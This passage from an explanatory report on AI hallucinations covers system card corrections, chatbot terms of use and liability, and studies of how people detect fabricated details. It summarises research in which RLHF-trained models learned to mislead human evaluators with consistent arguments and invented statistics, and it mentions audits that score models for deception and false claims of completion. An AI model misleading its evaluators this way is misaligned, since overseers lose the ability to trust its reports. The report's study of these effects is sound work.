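Reuel and Hardy also pointed out that a company can rerun its tests quickly and that better numbers help its marketing. That gives OpenAI a motive to keep its best figure, though the return to 4.2% does not easily fit such a simple explanation. Chen wants companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a result. Readers would then not have to guess whether the model or the measurement had improved.

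### Corrections and a mislabelled chart

Developers also make mistakes in their cards, and some list the corrections in a change log at the front. Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The next day it removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly credited to Mythos Preview, and corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. In June it replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The same month, it corrected "a 1M token limit" to an unlimited token budget in the card for Opus 4.8 (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes).

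OpenAI's log for the Astra card shows a more substantial correction on 22 September, 19 days after publication. OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, its test of health answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The log does not list the old scores. For the clinician version of the test, the launch post gives 63.4% and the revised card gives 64.7%, so the change on that version was probably small.

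Few of these errors would affect what a user decides to check. Logging corrections makes cards more trustworthy because readers can at least see that something changed and usually what, although a developer that logs its corrections may look more careless than one that makes them silently.

An error in a chart in the Mythos Preview card is more troubling, because the chart concerns honesty and the error reverses its meaning. Anthropic asked models directly whether made-up concepts, theories and research existed. It also asked indirect questions that assumed they did, such as how people typically apply a concept. Anthropic counted a model as dishonest if it rejected an idea when asked directly but answered as if it were real when the user seemed to believe in it.

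In the 8 April version, Anthropic captioned the chart of results "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80%. Below the chart, Anthropic describes the model as the most consistent and the most likely to push back on false premises. This description matches the chart only if the bars show honesty. A nearby chart, on requests that depend on a missing tool or missing context, has the same problem. Its caption calls the measure a hallucination rate, and Mythos Preview again has the highest bars, but Anthropic writes that it had the lowest rate. The private wiki jc-aiwiki lists a further round of corrections on 14 April without describing them.

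Anyone who looked only at the charts would have mistaken Anthropic's best model on these tests for its worst. The first chart is useful when read correctly. If 80% is the honesty rate, the model still failed on about a fifth of these deliberately difficult questions, so it is safer to ask whether a theory or study exists before asking what follows from it, and safer still to look it up.

### How the cards differ

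Google publishes model cards, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes as "simple, structured overviews" of how it designed and evaluated each model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the cards are meant to give essential information, including known limitations and safety performance. They are often intended for people who build on the model. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company says it included more information than before in the hope that this will help developers make more robust and responsible applications.

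Anthropic's card for Opus 5, by contrast, runs to more than 190 pages. It includes the cube puzzle and the reviewer's objection, which a short overview would probably omit. However, a user with a question about dates or citations has to find the closed-book results on page 106, after long chapters on weapons, hacking and misuse. A long card gives a determined reader much more information than a short one but is harder to read. With either kind, most users still need a few plain sentences about what to check.

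Cards from a single developer also vary in what they test. In its April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported three closed-book tests in English, a fourth in twelve languages, and the test of false premises. The honesty chapter of the July card for Opus 5 has only one closed-book test, with every question drawn from AA-Omniscience. The test in twelve languages used facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of those languages, so it gave some indication of how well a model recalls obscure facts in, say, Hindi or Korean. Anthropic does report more general multilingual tests for Opus 5, and warns that output quality varies by language. But a Korean speaker can learn less from the July card than from the April one about whether to check an obscure date more carefully than an English speaker would.

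Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 5 ran the model through about 3,200 simulated sessions and scored each for deception, important omissions and false claims of completion, among many other things. The average scores depend heavily on which scenarios Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic says they are useful mainly for comparing models. A deployer can use them to help choose a model, but a user can't work out from them whether one report in ten or one in a thousand omits something important.

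The card a user consults may not describe the model that wrote the answer. Anthropic's filters can redirect a request from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.2 routes many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Opus 4.8 is less accurate than Opus 5 on closed-book questions but hallucinates less, so the user would need to know which model replied before applying either set of results.

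### From a published rate to a particular answer

Suppose a system card did state that 1% of a model's claims in ordinary use were false. If errors were independent, an answer with 50 claims would have a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one false claim.

This calculation assumes that every claim has the same 1% chance of being false. It also assumes independence, meaning that one false claim makes the others no more or less likely to be false. Both assumptions often fail in real answers, because obscure details are more likely to be wrong than common facts and errors tend to cluster.

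Without assuming that errors are independent, a 1% rate of false claims is compatible with anything from 1% to 50% of 50-claim answers containing an error, depending on how the false claims cluster. These answers contain half a false claim each on average, so the share with any error is 0.5 divided by the average number of false claims in the faulty answers. If each faulty answer contains five false claims, 10% of answers are faulty. The share falls to 1% if every claim in the faulty answers is false, and rises to 50% if no answer contains more than one false claim.

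The error rates that Aigazine reports for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% per claim and 5.8% per reply, suggest that this problem occurs in practice. If errors were independent and all major, these rates would fit replies with only seven or eight claims. Many replies contain more claims than that, so either the errors cluster or many of them are minor.

Differences between kinds of claim matter even more to someone deciding what to check. Imagine that 45 of the 50 claims are common knowledge, each with a 0.1% chance of being false, and that the other five are details such as dates, quotations and page numbers, each with a 9.1% chance. The average is still 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is false is about 41%, almost the same as before. But a user who checks just the five details, and corrects any that are wrong, reduces that chance to about 4%.

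The user would need error rates for different kinds of claim to choose those five with confidence. Anthropic reports Opus 5's closed-book results for all 41 topics combined. OpenAI counts Astra's replies that contain any factual error, so a wrong page number counts the same as a wrong diagnosis.

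## Warnings and terms of use that make users responsible

Few people read a system card before using a chatbot, but most see some warning about its answers. Chatbots commonly show a line near the text box saying that the assistant can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Help pages give more detail to anyone who looks for them. The terms of use, which people accept by using the service, make this checking a duty and limit what the company owes them if an answer is false.

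A warning or a contract clause can inform people about errors, impose a duty to check, or exclude liability, meaning the company does not have to pay for the harm an error causes. Companies often put all three in one paragraph, so they are easy to confuse. "Answers may be wrong" tells people about errors but doesn't require them to check. "You must check every answer" imposes a duty but leaves open who pays if the user doesn't check. "We will pay nothing" applies even to a user who checked every answer carefully but missed an error.

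### Advice on the help page

The warning on the screen probably reaches far more people than any other, but it is the same under every answer and is too short to explain which answers are doubtful.

OpenAI's help page about whether ChatGPT tells the truth is more specific, listing wrong dates and definitions, made-up quotations and studies, and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. It also warns of faults that a reader would miss by checking one sentence at a time, such as presenting a single perspective as the whole truth or misstating how far scientists agree. OpenAI advises users who need accuracy to open the cited links themselves. It also advises against asking ChatGPT whether it wrote a particular essay, because it may make up the answer, so a teacher can't rely on it to check suspicious homework.

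This is close to the few plain sentences that most users need. It includes no error rates, however, so readers learn what to check first but not how often to expect errors.

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, users agree to comply with "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies we make available to you". A strict reader could therefore argue that the help page's tip to always verify quotations is part of the contract, although a help page is normally just advice. The equivalent clause in OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* covers only a list of named policies, which doesn't include the help page.

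### What OpenAI's users agree to

In its March 2023 terms, OpenAI (2023) told users that they "should" evaluate the accuracy of outputs as appropriate for their use. Under the terms in force since 1 January 2026, users "must" do so "before using or sharing" the output. OpenAI may have made the wording stricter because it expected people to use the answers for more serious things, or because it wanted a firmer defence if somebody sued. Rising error rates are an unlikely reason, since the models became more accurate in those years.

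Taken literally, the clause covers every use. Someone who asks ChatGPT when a film came out and tells a friend without checking would break the contract. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend accounts for breaches, though it seems very unlikely to do so for something so minor. The clause also refers to accuracy "for your use case", which suggests that a trivial use needs very little evaluation. The duty probably matters most in a dispute, where OpenAI could argue that the user had agreed to check.

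If an output is about a particular person, OpenAI forbids users to base anything on it that could seriously affect that person's rights or circumstances, even if they have checked it. OpenAI's examples include decisions about employment, housing, credit and medical care. A manager who asks ChatGPT to summarise a job application may not use the summary to decide whether to hire the applicant, even after verifying every line.

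The terms also exclude most liability. OpenAI provides the service "as is", without warranty that it will be accurate or free of errors, and users accept that they rely on outputs at their sole risk. OpenAI excludes indirect losses and caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Where the law permits these limits, a subscriber who pays $20 a month and loses $5,000 because ChatGPT gave a false tax deadline could recover at most $240, and perhaps nothing if the loss counts as indirect. A user of the free version could recover at most $100.

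The European terms repeat the duty to evaluate word for word but treat liability very differently. OpenAI commits to providing the service to consumers with reasonable skill and care, leaves their statutory rights intact and lets them sue in their local courts. The terms have no "as is" clause for consumers. If OpenAI has acted with professional diligence, it accepts responsibility only for losses that result from its breach of the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to them. A loss from a false answer might well be foreseeable, since OpenAI warns of false answers in the same terms. A court would still have to decide how much weight to give the user's failure to check.

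Users in London and New York therefore have the same duty to check the model's answers but different legal claims if an answer turns out to be wrong. OpenAI can evidently offer the service and ask users to verify answers without excluding nearly all liability.

European users who work commercially get much less protection, and the $100 cap and California law still apply to them. Businesses must also indemnify OpenAI, meaning they pay its costs if a third party makes a claim over their use of the service. Organisations that buy ChatGPT Enterprise or build on the models accept sole responsibility under OpenAI's *Business Terms* for evaluating outputs for accuracy. These deployers may pass that duty on to their own customers in another contract.

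### Copilot and "entertainment purposes"

Microsoft offers its assistant, Copilot, in Windows, on the web and in its office software. In its terms for individual users, effective 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) told people to check Copilot's answers before making decisions or acting. It also warned that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", that people should not rely on it for important advice, and that they used it at their own risk.

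In the chatbot's early days, when people still had to join a waiting list, Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* described the services as being for entertainment purposes and prohibited users from seeking any advice from them. By October 2025 Microsoft had narrowed the ban to important advice, but had also added the word "only" to the description of the service as being for entertainment purposes.

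That word is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which has rules for shopping through Copilot and for "Actions", automated tasks that Copilot carries out for the user. Microsoft made users solely responsible for these tasks and their consequences. It also gave no warranty and required every user to indemnify it, whereas OpenAI requires this only of businesses. A private person who posted a false and defamatory answer from Copilot could therefore owe Microsoft its legal costs under the contract.

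The clause drew press attention in spring 2026, largely because of how Microsoft advertises Copilot. Android Authority contrasted it with the promotion of Copilot as a way to come up with new business strategies, and TechSpot with the marketing of Copilot+ PCs and the assistant's place in Windows 11. Microsoft had a partial defence, because the terms did not cover the Microsoft 365 Copilot products sold to businesses unless a product stated that they did, so some of the mockery concerned customers with a different contract. Microsoft nevertheless told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot was meant for all uses, and ITPro reported that the company had confirmed the terms needed updating. According to TweakTown's *Microsoft's Copilot terms say it's for 'entertainment purposes only'*, the company attributed the phrase to the product's past and planned to change it in the next update.

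The clause about entertainment gave users almost no useful information. People who draft letters with Copilot know they are not doing it for entertainment, and the phrase does not help them tell a correct answer from a false one. The advice to check answers before acting on them was much more useful, but the press mostly ignored it.

It has also become harder to know which document applies to which Copilot. In August 2026 Microsoft began combining its consumer and enterprise apps into one product (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Unifies Consumer and Enterprise Copilot in Push for Single AI Platform*, 2026). The same month, Microsoft (2026) published an explanatory note on Copilot that applies only to people signed in with a personal account. It has a separate document for work and school accounts. According to a summary of changes to its general services agreement, effective 30 September, Microsoft (2026)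 renamed the Copilot section and clarified which versions it covers. An employee who uses Copilot at work and at home may have to consult different guidance for each account.

Other companies also promote their models without guaranteeing what they produce. TechSpot quotes a clause in which xAI, the developer of Grok, warns that outputs may contain hallucinations or be unsuitable for the user's purpose. OpenAI says in its terms that it is constantly working to make its services more accurate, but it gives no warranty that they are accurate. Companies can consistently do both, since a service could be right 99% of the time and as good as advertised, yet still be unable to guarantee the next answer. Advertising a product for a purpose that the contract advises against is much harder to justify, and Microsoft did this if its business advertisements covered the personal version of Copilot.

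### Six contracts compared

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, analysed the consumer terms of six services from the position of an EU resident. They chose two from large technology companies (Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot), two from outside the United States (China's DeepSeek and Le Chat, from France's Mistral) and two from prominent newer companies (OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude). They archived the terms on 6 November 2025 and included linked documents only if the company had made them part of the contract, for a total of 21 documents.

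The codebook had 59 questions, including whether the company promised any level of quality and who was liable for outputs. A warning that the model hallucinates counted as a measure of quality only if the company said when or how often. Four annotators worked in six different pairs, one for each service, and the members of each pair answered the questions separately.

The pairs of annotators initially disagreed in 86 cases. In 57, only one annotator had recorded an answer, and in 29 the two had recorded different answers. If each case concerned one question, they disagreed on about a quarter of the 354 answers. An annotator with experience of legal terms then settled every case with the pair. Copilot accounted for 24 of the disagreements and DeepSeek for 23, but Le Chat, whose terms fit in a single document, accounted for only two. The annotators were researchers reading closely with a list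 of questions, so an ordinary user would presumably miss more.

Copilot's terms were also hard to find. The link in the service redirected to a marketing page, so users who followed it would not have reached the terms or their "entertainment" clause. The researchers found the Copilot Terms of Use only through a web search.

None of the six companies gave any assurance of accuracy, performance or stability, on free or paid accounts. All mentioned technical risks such as inaccuracy, but none warned of specific harms to the user. All made users liable for outputs as well as inputs and reserved the right to suspend or end the service for violations, but none explained how users could meet their responsibilities. The companies promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms but could change the service without notice, so a user who has learned where a model tends to go wrong may suddenly be using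 a different one.

For Anthropic and Google, the table below gives what Pandit and colleagues found in November 2025.

| Terms | Information about errors | Duty on the user | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe, 2026 | Output may be inaccurate | Evaluate before using or sharing | "As is"; capped at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, Europe, consumers | The same | The same | Reasonable skill and care; statutory rights remain |
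| Microsoft, Copilot, October 2025 | Answers may be convincing but wrong | Check before deciding or acting | No warranty; every user indemnifies Microsoft |
| Anthropic, Claude | Mentions technical risks | Keep outputs within the company's rules | "As is"; no assurance of accuracy |
| Google, Gemini | Mentions technical risks | Keep outputs within the company's rules | No "as is" clause, but no assurance of accuracy |

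The finding that no company offered guidance needs some care. Pandit and colleagues excluded pages that were merely informative, so their study did not cover OpenAI's help page, which advises users to verify quotations and open links. They acknowledge this, but argue that consumers should not have to search for such pages. They also consider it unreasonable to expect ordinary consumers to use system cards. Both points seem right, but they support a criticism of where companies put their guidance, which is milder than the claim that companies offer none.

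### Can users do what the contract asks?

Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms give users duties they cannot carry out. An output depends on the model, the company's hidden instructions to it, and the user's request. The company controls the first two, so if an output breaks the rules, the user can only reword the request. The company uses filters to decide what counts as a violation, and it does not explain how they work. Yet the contract makes the user solely responsible for the outcome, and users could lose their accounts over a violation.

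This argument is strong for outputs that are objectionable as soon as the model produces them. If a model copies a protected text or produces something its developer forbids, the user may have no way to predict it. Users may also be unable to foresee other copyright problems, since only the developer knows what it trained the model on.

Factual errors are different because most of the harm comes later, when somebody relies on them. A user can't stop a model from inventing an article by Marta Ellingsen in the *Journal of Rural Hydrology*, but can check the journal's table of contents before citing the article. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate outputs at this point, before using or sharing them. Much of what Pandit and colleagues coded as responsibility for outputs concerned the companies' rules on legality, copyright and safety, so their result does not show that users cannot check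 facts.

But users cannot check some facts. A user who asks a model to test some software may have no access to the log that would show whether it ran the tests. A patient may be able to confirm that a medical article exists but not judge whether it supports the proposed dose. These users can still comply by not using the output or by asking someone who knows more, though that may defeat the purpose of using the service.

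The argument is also correct that without an error rate, a user can check a particular fact but cannot work out how much checking is worthwhile. Pandit and colleagues want companies to give consumers unambiguous information about quality and to state clearly in the contract how much control the company has over outputs. A company could provide the quality information without guaranteeing any single answer, for example by stating how often its model invents references in ordinary use. Pandit and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that either the services are incapable of good quality or the companies use disclaimers to avoid their legal responsibilities. The published tests suggest a third possibility, that the services are good on average but unpredictable in any particular case.

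### Unfair terms under EU law

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term in a consumer contract is unfair if it is contrary to good faith and causes a significant imbalance between the parties, to the consumer's detriment. Good faith includes dealing openly, using plain language and not exploiting the consumer's inexperience or weak bargaining position. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, but a listed term is not automatically unfair.

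Pandit and colleagues match the AI companies' terms to three entries in that annex. The first covers terms that limit the consumer's rights when the company performs badly, which they compare with the companies' refusal to promise any quality. The second covers changes to the service without a valid reason. The third covers terms that let a company decide for itself whether its service conforms to the contract. They reason that if the terms state no measure of quality, consumers cannot show that the service has fallen short.

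They conclude that most of these terms are potentially unfair and recommend that consumer authorities investigate. The only clause they call unfair within the meaning of the directive, rather than potentially unfair, is DeepSeek's, which applied Chinese law wherever the consumer lived and sent disputes to China. They did not examine the laws of individual member states, or the companies' marketing, which can affect what a consumer may reasonably expect.

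The demand that users check facts is probably not the weakest part of these contracts. OpenAI states it briefly and plainly, and checking protects the user as well as the company. The imbalance is much clearer where a company also refuses to take responsibility for its own mistakes. OpenAI's European terms have less of this problem because they commit the company to skill and care and protect statutory rights. Pandit and colleagues coded an earlier version, from April 2025, and reported that every service except Gemini had an "as is" disclaimer. They add that ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat later updated some of their terms or policies, but that several of the important problems persisted in a preliminary look.

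Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI limited their disclaimers to what the law permits. This may help keep them lawful, but consumers then have to find out which parts apply to them. Few people would hire a lawyer to interpret the terms of a free chatbot. Some would presumably believe the disclaimer and give up a valid claim, so it might protect the company even where a court would refuse to enforce it.

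### What a warning can achieve

Pandit and colleagues cite earlier research showing that consumers tend not to read terms of use because the documents are long and confusing. A duty in the contract may therefore have legal consequences for someone who never learned of it, and developers have to rely almost entirely on the on-screen notice to inform users.

People who know about the risk may not check either. TechSpot mentions at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business in which engineers had let an AI coding bot make changes without enough oversight. Amazon later attributed the outages to user error. The engineers presumably knew that such tools make mistakes, so a written warning would have told them little new. TechSpot also refers to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's result over evidence that contradicts it. Two incidents can't show how often warnings fail, but they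 suggest that knowing about the risk is not always enough.

A notice that is the same under every answer has limited effect, even if everyone reads it. Suppose a user receives 100 answers, five of them false, and checks ten at random. If checking always reveals an error, the user will find an average of 0.5 errors. If a notice persuades the user to check 20 answers, the average rises to one, leaving four undetected. If the user instead discards 20 answers without checking them, an average of 19 of those will be correct.

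Now suppose the service marks 20 answers as doubtful, and these include four of the five false ones. A user who checks those 20 finds four errors instead of one. Developers may not be able to target warnings this well because, as Yona and colleagues argue, a model's confidence only imperfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. But even if the marked answers included only two of the five false ones, the user would find twice as many errors with the same effort.

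A chatbot could show the advice to verify quotations, data and references only under answers that include any of these. This would be simpler than a notice that depends on an estimate of the model's confidence. The notice would appear less often, so people might take longer to start ignoring it, and it would point to something they can look up.

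## How well people notice fabricated details

Few people have time to look up every detail in an AI's answer. Most probably check only what seems doubtful, so an error that reads well tends to go unchecked. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept an output they should have rejected or checked.

Two rates describe how well a reader notices fabricated details. The detection rate is the share of false items the reader rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true items the reader rejects. Both are needed because a reader who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but has not distinguished false items from true ones.

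### Experiments on reading AI output

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, asked 419 adults in the United States to judge answers to general-knowledge questions. For each of 54 questions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a true answer, a version with subtle fabrications and a version with gross ones. One true answer gave a colour as white. The subtle version changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the gross version changed it to neon green and mentioned a secret kept by the world's space agencies. Each person saw six answers of each kind and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. They spent about 13 minutes on all 18, so few can have looked much up.

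Participants rated 28.56% of the subtle fabrications and 52.94% of the gross ones as inaccurate, and 72.28% of the true answers as accurate. Random ratings would have scored 40% on each. But the scoring was harsh because "unsure" always counted as wrong, so a reader who doubted a claim, and might have looked it up in real life, scored the same as one who believed it. On average, people rated subtle fabrications lower than true answers (3.21 against 3.99), so they noticed something, though often not enough to reject the answer. These figures combine people who saw a warning, who detected 32% of subtle fabrications, with people who did not, who detected 25%.

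People do much better when they have just seen the evidence. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people, mostly students, a picture for six seconds and then a sentence about it from a small AI model, one word at a time. Half of the 120 sentences were false. Participants judged 84.29% of the sentences correctly, and their accuracy on different kinds of false sentence ranged from 86% to 91%. If those rates cover all the false sentences, participants caught about 88% of them and wrongly rejected about a fifth of the true ones.

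In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people judged AI models' answers about passages several thousand words long. They had the passage but only three minutes per answer, too little time to go through it. All had experience of this kind of reading, and many were teachers, writers or editors. They accepted between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers from the initial versions of the models. Ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each computer program and could run it, accepted 30% of the faulty ones.

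Programmers miss many errors even without such a tight limit. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six small tasks to do with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

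| Study | Readers | Task | False items caught | True items wrongly doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | 419 adults online | Rate answers to general questions | 29% (subtle), 53% (gross) | 28%, including "unsure" |
| Zhu and colleagues | 27 people, mostly students | Compare a sentence with a picture just seen | About 88% | About 20% |
| Wen and colleagues, answers | 35 experienced readers | Judge an answer about a long passage | 53–59% | No separate rate; 41–43% of all verdicts wrong |
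| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 students | Judge a program | 70% | No separate rate; 31% of all verdicts wrong |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Find and fix hidden defects | 39% | Success measured on defects only |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Wen and colleagues counted an evaluator who was exactly 50% confident in an answer as having caught the error, whereas the experiment with general questions counted doubt as a miss. Fixing a defect is also harder than suspecting one. Still, scoring alone can't explain a range from 29% to 88%. The main difference is probably that people in the picture experiment could compare each sentence with something they remembered clearly, while chatbot users are usually asking because they don't know the answer.

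### Whether a missed error leaves any trace of doubt

People sometimes advise users to check whatever feels wrong, which works only if false statements feel wrong. Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of such a reaction by recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) while participants read.

False words that participants later recognised as false produced stronger brain responses than true words, starting about a tenth of a second after the word appeared. Responses to the false words they missed did not differ significantly from responses to true words in any time window or brain region. If this is right, readers who miss an error have no suppressed unease to notice, so trying to listen to their instincts would not help.

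The result is only suggestive. With 27 participants, the experiment could reliably detect medium or large differences but could have overlooked a small one. Participants also missed few false sentences, perhaps seven each, which left little data on misses. Programs trained to classify words from the brain signals separated recognised false words from true ones very well, but did no better than chance at separating missed false words from true ones. However, the programs also failed to separate recognised false words from missed ones, even though the average brain responses to the two differed in some regions. The training data may have contained too few missed words.

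People's accounts of their own experience fit the idea that they don't sense the errors they miss. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) conducted a written online survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used chatbots, 82% knew that hallucinations existed and 68% believed they had encountered one. Among those who believed they had, 58% described poor quality as the main sign, and only 5% mentioned intuition or common sense.

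Surveys, like the error reports users send to OpenAI, include only the errors that somebody noticed, so they don't establish that hallucinations are usually of poor quality. One survey participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected," and almost anyone who uses a chatbot regularly could say the same.

### Invented references in published papers

Academic publishing provides a test outside the laboratory. Authors, reviewers and editors all have a chance to notice an invented reference before a paper is published, and readers can later check whether the cited work exists.

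Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from six conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. They used software to compare the papers' references with databases of published work, then checked by hand the 2,950 papers with at least one unmatched title. They found 295 papers with at least one reference that apparently matched no real work. Only 20 of these were from 2024, while 154 were from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025, where they made up 3.7% of all papers. Of those 154, 105 were in the main programme or the associated *Findings* volume rather than in workshops and side tracks.

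These papers are written by and for people who study language models, so ignorance of hallucination is unlikely to explain why the references went unnoticed. Some of the references had visible signs of error, such as the note "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024" in a paper published in 2025. But a typical paper at these conferences has 39 references, and the software flagged only one or two in about two-thirds of the affected papers. Sakai and colleagues argue that only a reviewer who works very close to the cited topic would be likely to notice, and that reviewers often have limited time to judge unfamiliar subjects.

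*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) documents a similar rise in computing education research, where it identifies 30 invented references in 14 papers. At the field's SIGCSE symposium, the number of invented references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 had a real title and the right venue but the wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field. An expert might find that reference more convincing than someone outside the field would, because the names are familiar.

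Neither count gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many invented references reviewers caught, or how many reviewers read the reference lists. The true number of misses is probably higher than 295, since the search covered only references that mentioned certain venues and the people checking by hand gave papers the benefit of the doubt. Some of the false references may have come from faulty entries in search engines or reference managers rather than from language models.

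### Recognising AI authorship is a different skill

Many experiments test whether people can tell AI writing from human writing. They don't measure whether people notice factual errors, because a person can know that ChatGPT wrote a paragraph without knowing which sentence in it is false. Most chatbot users are in this position. Recognizing AI writing also doesn't show that the content is false, since an AI paraphrase of a true news story is still true.

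In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had people rate news fragments on two separate sliders, one for whether a person or a machine had written the fragment and one for whether it was legitimate or fake. In 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, participants couldn't reliably distinguish machine text from human text. However, about 98% of the fragments came from machines, so the comparison included very few human texts. The sample is also hard to interpret because the totals imply about two judgments per person, while the paper reports a median of 12.

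Other research also mostly finds that people struggle to tell whether AI wrote a text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews studies in which accuracy was often close to chance, including one of academic reviewers who tried to identify AI-written abstracts. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports an exception, in which raters were good at identifying AI-written survey answers. Answers that other detection methods had flagged seemed more polished and detailed to the raters. The paper suggests that the raters succeeded largely because few people who use AI in surveys currently try to hide it.

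Polish and detail are useful clues to authorship, but they could easily mislead a reader looking for false statements. Readers would accept a false answer with exact dates and tidy prose more easily than a clumsy true one.

General suspicion doesn't seem to help much either. *Industrialized Deception* (2026), from the same research group as the slider experiment, reports that people who were more suspicious of news were no more accurate, and that fatigue lowered detection of fakes by 10.2 percentage points. The fatigue result conflicts somewhat with *Can Humans Tell?*, in which tired participants called more items fake, which should have raised their detection of fakes. That paper also links familiarity with fake news to better judgment, while *Industrialized Deception* describes the link with accuracy as negligible. Both papers suggest, however, that people judge less well after a long session.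 In the slider experiment, the decline began after about 30 items, and a typical conference paper has more references than that.

### Why false details are convincing

People tend to believe text that is easy to read. Ryser and colleagues cite experiments in which participants rated fluent, well-structured answers as more trustworthy, whether or not they were true. Judging text by its fluency is sensible with human authors, since careless writing and careless research often go together, but it fails with language models because they learn grammar far more reliably than obscure facts. Shao cautions in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that the persuasive effect of fluency and tone in hallucinations still needs empirical testing.

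Consistency across several sentences may do more than smooth prose to keep readers from noticing errors. Before further training, the models Wen and colleagues used sometimes produced arguments that began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, and readers caught these easily. After the training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and readers accepted more of those answers.

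Listeners reasonably take an exact figure as a sign of knowledge, because a person who says that 38% of wells failed a test has normally seen a measurement. A language model can produce such a figure without one. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and the evaluator agreed with the answer, giving the statistics as a reason. References have a similar effect. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant, but lost that trust once they looked the references up.

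Readers can notice that a statement contradicts the facts only if they know those facts. Nothing in the earlier passage about Halversted would alert a reader who had never heard of the place. That reader would find another figure, such as 18%, just as plausible.

In the programming experiment, self-rated beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the trend is what one would expect. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowing Python seems to have mattered more than knowing how AI tools behave, which suggests that general training in AI may not enable people to spot errors in subjects they don't know.

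People usually hedge when they are unsure, so a listener who hears no hedging infers that the speaker knows. Ryser and colleagues describe research in which coherent language and a confident tone led users to overestimate a model's reliability. Tone is hard to separate from the other causes, because an answer that states an exact date without hedging is both confident and specific.

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, is another reason people miss fabricated details. It depends on the reader's experience of the machine, whereas the earlier causes lie in the text or in what the reader knows. In a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Ryser and colleagues cite, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

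Checking less is sometimes a reasonable choice. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users, several of whom deliberately checked less when little was at stake. But others checked less because the tool had been right before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

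The experiment suggests that such renewed care can fade very quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty. The experiment is worth repeating with more people.

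Dissanayake and colleagues also describe a longer-term version of the problem, citing Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the people supervising it get less of the practice they need to notice its failures. One of the 12 interviewees said their own coding skills were getting rusty.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Airport screeners and radiologists spend most of their time looking at bags without weapons and scans without tumours. In about twenty years of research, psychologists have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that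 untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one item in ten contains a target. Training doesn't remove the effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners and is hard to reduce.

Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from harmless items, and the threshold is how much evidence the person needs before raising an alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity but raised the threshold a great deal. Professionals' thresholds shifted about as much as novices'. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift may be somewhat smaller than the published one.

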